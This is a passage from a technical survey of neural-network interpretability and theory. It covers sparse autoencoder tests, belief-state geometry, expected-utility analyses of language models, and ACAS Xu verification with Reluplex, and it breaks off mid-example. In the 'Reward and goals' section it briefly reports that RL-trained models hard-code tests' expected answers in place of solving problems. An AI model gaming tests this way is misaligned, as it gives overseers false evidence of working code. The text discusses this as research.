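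This method keeps the toy model's assumptions that features are directions, that only a few are active at once, and that they can be treated as independent, since the penalty applies to each latent separately. There is evidence against all of these assumptions as a general description. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Features also form hierarchies. If one latent stands for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", the autoencoder can reduce its penalty by leaving the general latent off whenever the specific one is on. The general latent then no longer stands for all words that start with L, though it seems to.

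When researchers apply a sparse autoencoder to a language model, they also have to assume that the sparse description it finds is the one the model uses. The toy model didn't need this assumption, because the experimenters chose the features and could look up their directions in W.

### Tests with a known or random answer

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on artificial data built to satisfy it. They generated activations in 100 dimensions as sparse sums of 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents, one for each feature. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other leading types recovered almost none, and one of them found only 3 of the 3,200, even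 though their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance.

The team then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common ones. Earlier tests had been more encouraging, but they typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many. These results show that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. They don't count against superposition, because the artificial data had exactly the structure the theory describes.

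Nobody can check the features of real language models directly, so Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained models with random ones. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and for the models before training. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

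A language model then wrote explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder and used each explanation to judge which words in a text had activated its latent. In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smaller models.

A random network has learned nothing, so its latents can't be learned concepts. Heap and colleagues suggest that some of the structure is already in the text. Most words and topics are rare, so the input to a layer may be a sparse sum of features, Dz. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, a sum of the same sparse features in new directions. They also show that random networks may make their inputs look sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

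The trained and random models differed in ways that the average score didn't reflect. Latents from the random models tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained models, latents from deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these latents still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found what a model has learned, not that autoencoders fail to find it.

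Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version they fixed the directions d₁, d₂, … at random values and trained the rest. In another they did the same with the part that decides when each latent is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, the partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's output.

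However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The constraint therefore leaves room for a lot of learning.

### Different features from different seeds

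If a model has one true set of features, autoencoders trained on it separately should learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of a small Pythia model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the initial weights. They then paired the latents of one autoencoder with those of the other to maximise overall similarity, once using incoming weights and once using outgoing weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

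Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight autoencoders. Many of these latents were interpretable, so each run probably misses some meaningful features.

How much autoencoders disagree across seeds depends on their type. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found their training robust across two seeds, and earlier work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. Those autoencoders were smaller and used the standard penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this older design is more stable than TopK. This makes TopK's success on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data harder to interpret, because TopK recovered the most true features there but is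 among the designs that agree least across seeds on real models.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would reappear in a separately trained autoencoder. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In an artificial example, the team showed that autoencoders can agree on a low-dimensional region of the activation space while disagreeing about the directions within it, much as two people can draw different axes on the same map. So part of the disagreement between seeds comes from treating each feature as a single direction, as the toy model does. As with the competing circuits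 of Méloux and colleagues, none of these descriptions is clearly the right one.

### Are the features useful?

An inexact description can still be useful, as the simple pendulum formula is for narrow swings. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind once made scaling up sparse autoencoders one of its two main goals. In 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported tests of whether autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting when users ask for something harmful.

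They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, with 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples. The test examples came from different sources and included methods of disguising harmful requests that were absent from the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. The team expected detectors built on a few latents to do well here, because relying on only a few meaningful concepts should make a detector less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

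The standard alternative, a linear probe, is a weighted sum of the raw activations. It scored above 0.999 on the test set, on a scale where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A detector based on a single latent could not fit the training data. A detector with about 20 latents could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new test set. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the raw activations. Its score on the test set fell by about 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

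The latents did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws. In a wider comparison of detectors, they found no way of adding autoencoders to the standard methods that consistently improved the results. In a later post on their probing work, they wrote that they had repeatedly found promising results for autoencoders that disappeared when they compared autoencoders with a strong enough method.

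Smith and colleagues decided to give research on autoencoders a lower priority. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that their experiment was a poor test. In his view, even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not beat a linear probe, because a classifier that uses few concepts does not necessarily generalise better. He thought it fairer to test autoencoders on tasks where people use their understanding of the latents. In one such experiment, he and his colleagues removed the influence of gender from a classifier of occupations by choosing which latents to switch off, without data labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had since worked well on the same task, which made the result less impressive.

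A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed applications and on known defects of autoencoders, and that a powerful method should not need such a long search for good uses. Both sides agreed that autoencoders are closer to a clustering method, which sorts data into helpful groups, than to a way of finding a model's true directions. Marks had never expected more than that and was less disappointed. The results matter much more to those who hoped for Elhage and colleagues' complete list of features, since a list that omits rare features can't be used to rule out a harmful mechanism. The 2026 results make this problem worse, because the features that autoencoders fail to recover are mostly rare.

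### Beliefs about a hidden source

The theory of optimal prediction applies to sequences from a source such as a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of several states that an observer can't see. At each step the source emits a symbol and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities for both. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the observer has to work out from the symbols so far how likely each state is. The list of these probabilities is called a belief state.

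Take a source with two equally likely states, which emits "heads" with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After one "heads", the probability that the source was in state A is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If the source then switches states with probability 0.1, the belief that it is now in A becomes 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.75. Another "heads" would raise this to 0.85 after the next possible switch, and "tails" would lower it to 0.32. The general rule combines both steps. It uses a list of current beliefs, η, and a table, T, which gives, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting the observed symbol and moving from the first to the second. The new belief is ηT divided by the sum of its entries.

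With two states, every belief is a point on a line between 0 and 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Plotting the belief that follows from every possible sequence produces a figure that depends only on the source. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a source called Mess3, with three states and the symbols A, B and C, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Its figure is a fractal, a shape that repeats at ever smaller scales, because each new symbol applies the same kind of update to all the earlier beliefs. The researchers predicted that a transformer trained on these sequences would contain this fractal.

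The test had four steps.

1. Train a small transformer to predict the next symbol of sequences from Mess3.
2. Run it on every possible input sequence and record the residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that the layers of this transformer successively add to.
3. Calculate the correct belief for each sequence from the known source.
4. Use linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that best match the three probabilities.

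The regression recovered the fractal, including much of its fine detail, with an average squared error of about 0.0004. Shai and colleagues then checked that the regression hadn't created the shape itself. It has only 195 adjustable numbers, and it worked about as well when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, and the error fell as the network learned, whereas many autoencoder scores barely differ between trained and random networks.

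### More than the next symbol

In Mess3, the odds of the next symbol determine the belief, so a network could seem to represent beliefs when it only represents its own predictions. In a simpler source, different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol. The source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who has seen only 0 and then 1 knows that the next digit is random and that the one after it is 0. An observer who has seen only 1 and then 0 can't tell whether that 0 was the random digit or the fixed 0 that starts the cycle. For this observer, the next digit also has even odds, but the one after it is 1 with probability 0.75. Because the two observers need different predictions a step later, a good predictor has to distinguish their situations.

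Shai and colleagues tested this with a source that emits two random digits followed by their exclusive or. The source has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. Distances between points in the network's representation closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). The odds of the next digit explained the distances much less well (R² = 0.31). This is better evidence than the fractal was that the network keeps information about digits beyond the next one.

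No single layer contained the whole figure, though, and the regression succeeded only on the activations of all the layers together. The theory allows for this, because the last layer only has to produce the next prediction and can lose distinctions that earlier layers keep. But this also makes the theory harder to refute, since a figure that is missing from one layer may be spread over several.

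In later work, Keenan Pepper found the same figures in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved the exclusive-or task perfectly, and its beliefs did not appear in a linear form. A network therefore has to keep the information to predict optimally, but the theory doesn't require a linear form. The use of a linear form by trained transformers is a finding about gradient descent, and the hand-built network would have given a misleading picture of trained ones.

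The regression also can't show that the transformer uses the figure. Shai and colleagues did not look for the mechanism that updates the beliefs. Someone could look for it with a version of the swap test used for modular addition. They would move the activations to the point for a different belief and check whether the later predictions change as the theory implies.

### From chosen sources to natural text

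Shai and colleagues could calculate the correct belief for every sequence because they had chosen the source. Elhage and colleagues had the same advantage with their toy model, and the pentagon is as clear a success as the fractal. Superposition became harder to test when researchers applied it to text, because they no longer knew the right answer and had to rely on indirect scores. Belief-state geometry has passed a more demanding test on transformers, but only on sources with three to five states and two or three symbols, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000.

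The theories also differ on sparsity. In superposition most features are zero at any moment, while a belief about Mess3 usually gives some probability to all three states. Each group of networks reflected the structure that the experimenters had put into the data, so neither result shows which theory better describes a language model. Both could be right about different parts of it. Shai and colleagues expect the relation between features and beliefs to be complicated, since a belief may involve several features, each of which may also appear in other beliefs.

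Board games are an intermediate case between artificial sources and text. In chess or Othello, the position on the board determines which moves can follow, so the belief state is the position, and researchers can calculate it even though they did not invent the games. Other teams have found the position in the activations of transformers trained on Othello moves. Autoencoders also extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, in contrast to Heap and colleagues' results for language.

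Formally, the theory extends to any text, because a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can represent any source of sequences. But extending it this way removes its most useful prediction. A belief about so many states would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so the transformer would have to compress it, and the theory doesn't yet predict which distinctions the transformer would keep. Researchers also couldn't calculate the correct beliefs to compare with the activations. If a language model's activations didn't match a proposed figure, the model might have compressed its beliefs, or it might not represent beliefs at all. Shai and colleagues say that telling these apart will need new methods.

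## Treating a language model as an expected-utility maximiser

A belief state is enough to predict a sequence but not to choose between actions. Decision theorists therefore add a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The idealised rational agent averages the utilities of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. If a language model resembled this agent, people who knew its utilities could predict its choices in untested situations.

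### The axioms and the theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this description. They considered preferences between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Modern versions of their theorem use four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
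- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still does so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher:

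Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) > Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome xᵢ. An observer can work out u from the agent's choices, after setting the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. If the agent is indifferent between a holiday and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the holiday has a utility of 0.7. The theorem shows that the agent chooses as if it calculated expected utilities, but does not require it to actually calculate them.

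### Whether capable agents must satisfy the axioms

The usual reason to expect capable agents to satisfy the axioms is that violating them can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It now has A again and $3 less, and it will make the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Many people in AI safety have inferred that training will remove such preferences from capable systems and leave expected-utility maximisers.

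Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports this inference. People often cite theorems that are supposed to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes its axioms and does not show what happens to agents that violate them.

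Completeness is the easiest axiom to violate without pursuing a dominated strategy. Suppose an agent can't rank a career in law against a career in music, and still can't when the law salary drops slightly. Its preferences are incomplete rather than indifferent, because an indifferent agent would prefer music after the pay cut. The agent might swap the better law job for music, and then music for the worse law job. It can avoid this loss, while its preferences remain incomplete, by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

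A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and has to rule out other money-pump arguments. Other critics use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. The money pump for circular preferences counts as one, and Thornley's example doesn't affect it. But this money pump gives no reason to expect a trained network to rank every pair of outcomes, so researchers have to find out whether the network does.

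### When any behaviour maximises something

Even if the theorem applies, it may have no practical content. A chatbot that answers "banana" to every prompt maximises a utility function over complete histories that equals 1 if every answer was "banana" and 0 otherwise. A similar function can be built for any deterministic agent by assigning 1 to the histories in which it does what it would do anyway. Knowing only that a language model maximises some utility function therefore doesn't help predict what it will do. Rohin Shah made this kind of argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, one of the main essays on LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page.

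The claim is more informative if the utility function has to take a simpler form, such as a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) focuses on such rewards, partly because scientists usually think of reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, and partly because rewards for whole histories are hard to learn.

This restriction excludes some goals. Suppose a machine goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its owner wants the colours to match but doesn't mind which colour. If red-red and blue-blue both earn the maximum total, M, the rewards for the four buttons add up to 2M. Red-blue and blue-red together use the same four buttons, so their totals also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. No Markov reward can therefore favour matching colours over mismatched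 ones.

A Markov reward function can still reward the chatbot for saying "banana". To rule this out, researchers can choose the outcomes before they see any choices, fit utilities to some of the choices, and try to predict the rest. The prediction can fail, since most patterns of choice among many outcomes don't fit a ranking. Even with three outcomes, two of the eight patterns of pairwise choices are cycles, so an agent that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

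### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried this with 23 language models. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They asked each model which of two outcomes, labelled A and B, it would prefer, and allowed only the letter as an answer. They asked each question ten times and repeated it with the options swapped. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

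Since the answers varied, the team fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome is a normally distributed random number with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x in Φ(1), or 84%, of cases.

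The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately in more capable models. The probability of a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the theorem requires. In questions with free-form answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, and were more accurate in larger models.

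Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. In their most striking example, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this rate from curves of the form U = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives, rather than asking the model for it directly. If two countries have the same a, the rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. The rate is tenfold when Δb is about 2.3a, so when a is small and the curves are nearly flat, a small difference in utility produces a large difference in the value of a life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* later repeated the exercise with a similar method. A commenter on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* thought that the models' ethical preferences were reasonably consistent, but that the size and probably the direction of those preferences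 changed with the framing.

### Option order and wording

Some models' answers depend on which option comes first. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two options, it tended to answer A regardless of which option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how models express indifference when the prompt doesn't let them state it. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split between the options. The fitted utilities then predict new choices better, which supports this interpretation.

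Critics replied that an option's position sometimes influences the choice more than the outcomes do. Averaging hides this. If a model always picks the first option, the averaged utilities give each option a 50% chance, but anyone who knows the order can predict the answer with certainty. A better approach is to measure the effect of position. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, added a term for position to their statistical model and found large position biases in several of the 20 language models they tested.

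The utilities seem less sensitive to wording. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors, changed the labels and put the questions after long software logs. The resulting utilities correlated strongly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models they checked most closely. These changes did not alter the outcomes, so they did not test whether the utilities extend sensibly to slightly different outcomes.

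Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by changing the outcomes. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and used a language model to write better and worse variants, producing seven ranked versions of each. They then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this condition, and the figure ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. Yet when the models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

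The condition is strict because one small dip makes a whole sequence fail, and a dip can occur even when the random-utility model holds. Suppose version 4 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, version 5 has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.5, and a rival statement has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Version 5 then beats version 4 in 56% of choices, but it beats the rival in only 80%, against 84% for version 4. The condition is also lenient, because a model passes if its choices don't depend on the differences between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, but its choices showed a significant trend in only 58% of sequences, the lowest share of any configuration.

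The ladders helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held out, so the models were responding to how good the versions were. But coherence did not increase steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%, from smallest to largest. With reasoning, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Coherence was lowest for religion and personal freedom, where people disagree and the training text presumably contains conflicting views.

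Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend when models chose between tasks that they then had to start or complete. Across 20 models from ten providers, more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles. These models covered a much wider range of ability than three sizes of one model, and the options differed more than neighbouring versions on a ladder. A utility function may rank dissimilar options well but be unreliable about small improvements.

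### From choices to other behaviour

An expected-utility maximiser should also work harder for a prize it values more. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the fitting procedure on religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, replicating Mazeika and colleagues' basic finding.

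They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Each task had one version offering an outcome with high utility for that model and another offering one with low utility. Judges who couldn't see the outcome on offer preferred the work from the high-utility version 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

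The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added an explicit appeal to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The prizes also had some effect, since the models' work was worse with a harmful prize than with no prize. The models may not have treated the ordinary prizes as real, or harmful prizes may have triggered habits from safety training. Still, the fitted utilities did not predict effort, so a preference found with forced choices may not guide a model's behaviour elsewhere.

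Stricter tests check whether the numerical values are consistent with each other. If someone would pay $8 for a mug and $5 for a pen, $3 should compensate them for swapping the mug for the pen. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that language models' estimates of what a person would pay don't add up in this way, and that no single utility function represents them faithfully. The estimates concern a user's preferences, so they don't establish whether the model has utilities of its own.

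Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate beliefs from preferences. They ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then look for the utilities that would best justify the decision. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as showing only moderate coherence. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a graded measure of how closely decisions follow expected utility. This suits the evidence better than a yes or no answer, because a model can follow expected utility closely in one kind of choice and poorly in another.

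### Reward and goals

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the network's actions and the computer changes the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score, or reward, seems an obvious candidate for the network's utility function. Alex Turner argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a simple version of the training procedure,

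change in weights = step size × reward × (direction that makes the action more likely).

The reward controls how much training changes the weights, and the network need not receive it as an input or represent it. Suppose we reward a robot whenever it eats pizza. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to the pizza, and these may only recognise pizza and steer towards it. Training can strengthen a desire for reward only if that desire already produces some of the rewarded actions. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and he does not expect training to produce one.

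In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without planning ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputes how much this leaves out, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A program that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward pursues reward because its designers built it to. Critics add that even a policy-gradient method could train a network that learns to plan for reward internally.

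They also point out that current language models trained by reinforcement learning often exploit flaws in their scoring, for example by writing code that contains a test's expected answers instead of solving the problem. Turner replies that this is a different phenomenon, in which the model has found an unintended solution that training rewards but is not seeking a high score for its own sake.

His own definition makes this reply harder to defend, since a program that passes the tests without solving the problem earns reward without completing the task. But one such case doesn't show that the model's goal is to get reward. It may have learned to make visible tests pass, and during training both goals lead to the same actions. An experiment would have to separate them, for example by offering more reward for leaving a test failing. Even if critics are right about some models, researchers can't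 identify a network's goal from the training procedure alone and have to examine the network or its choices.

### What competence implies about knowledge

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, avoid assumptions about rationality and start from how well an agent performs. They prove that an agent that is good enough at a range of goals must have learned how its environment works. Their premises are specific enough to check:

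- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current one. It has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes.
- The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
- The agent follows a fixed rule that turns its history and goal into an action. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

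Given these premises, anyone who knows the agent's rule can calculate an estimate of each P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 steps and 0.07 for goals with 101 steps.

A betting game illustrates the idea of the proof. A button opens a door with an unknown probability, and the agent will press it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent must choose whether to aim for the door opening at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent picks the second goal when k is small and the first when k is large. If it switches near k = 30, the probability is about 0.3. The agent couldn't switch at the right point without information about this probability, and the experimenter can extract that information from its choices.

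This result is more informative than the claim that an agent maximises some utility function. Theorems that support that claim can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the environment's true probabilities. Their algorithm is also the same for every agent, so the answer can't be built into it, as it could be with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or where in the network the information is. It also doesn't apply to agents concerned only with the next step, which Richens and colleagues prove can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities.

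They tested the method in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third premise. The algorithm still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Language models are further from meeting the premises. A model that works on a computer sees only part of its environment, and people change that environment while it works. It can't always return to an earlier state, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. It also usually picks its words at random from a distribution, so it doesn't follow a deterministic rule. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden information and randomness, but not to irreversible actions or changing environments.

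Some researchers already apply the theorem to language models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and also says that no general-purpose world model yet exists for the environments in which language models act. The two statements are compatible because the theorem applies only to agents that are competent at goals that take many steps.

Researchers could check that competence in a simple text game that meets the other premises. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so a model that achieves each required goal at least half the time has a δ of at most 0.5. With 101 steps and a P of 0.5, the error is then at most 0.1. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.71, which excludes nothing, because any estimate of P between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true value.

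## Aircraft collision avoidance: a verified network in an unverified loop

In the cases so far, researchers attributed algorithms, representations or utilities to networks. A verifier doesn't need any such description, because it works directly from the weights. In 2017 researchers used a verifier to prove properties of networks that tell drones how to avoid other aircraft. These networks became a standard test for verification tools, and later work on them showed how much a correct proof can leave out.

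### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it takes in seven quantities: the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's own previous advisory. It gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the drone need not turn. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

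The designers worked out the advisories in advance by dynamic programming, which calculates the best action in each state from the states that may follow it. The resulting table of scores needed hundreds of gigabytes. The designers cut it by a factor of 180, to a score for every advisory in each of 120 million states, but it still took up more than 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that this is too large for certified flight computers, and that less than 120 MB would be acceptable.

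They therefore trained a network to reproduce the table. If the two best advisories have similar scores, a network can get every score nearly right and still recommend the wrong one. A network trained with ordinary squared error reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. A loss that gave extra weight to errors that could change the ranking raised this to 90–94%. But running one large network took 50 times as long as looking up the table, so the team replaced it with 45 small ones that together take up about 3 MB, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time. In 10 million simulated encounters, there were 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters with the final networks and 1.47 with the table.

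Simulations can only sample a continuous range of inputs, so they can't show that a network never gives a dangerous advisory. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove the absence of dangerous advisories in particular situations. Each network they studied has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, arranged in six hidden layers of 50.

### Writing a property

A property consists of a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. In these networks, the advisory with the lowest score wins. One of the properties covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

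- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder lies within 0.06 radians, or 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead.
- Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so the aircraft are flying in almost opposite directions.
- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. A program verifies this by searching for a violation, meaning an input within these ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If the program shows that no violation exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the ranges.

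Apart from the ReLUs, the problem consists of linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method solves efficiently. But the simplex method can't handle a ReLU, because a ReLU follows one equation when its input is positive and another when it is negative.

### Bounds and splits

The two-neuron network for |x|, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), showed the difficulty on a small scale. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for their shared input, so for x between −1 and 1 it gives y an upper bound of 2. Reaching that bound would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Splitting on the sign of x gives the true maximum of 1.

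Tighter bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When we add these bounds, the x terms cancel, leaving an upper bound of exactly 1 on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

In larger networks, such bounds usually leave some neurons uncertain, meaning they could be on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Only these neurons count toward the limit of 2ⁿ cases, and a network may need fewer. The |x| network has two uncertain neurons but needs only two cases, because both neurons depend on the sign of x. If the cases depended on the signs of n separate inputs, all 2ⁿ combinations could occur.

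Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, postpones splitting for as long as it can. It treats each neuron's incoming sum and its output as two separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values that don't fit the neuron's activation function. To check whether y can reach 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1, it would proceed roughly as follows.

1. Set y to 1.5 and, to make the sum work, set the first neuron's output to 1.5.
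2. The first neuron's incoming sum is still 0, so raise it to 1.5. This makes x equal to 1.5, which is outside the allowed range.
3. Move x back to 1. The first neuron can then output only 1, so the second must output 0.5. But its incoming sum is −1, so its output should be 0.
4. Keep making repairs of this kind. When one neuron has needed five, split on it. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no violation exists.

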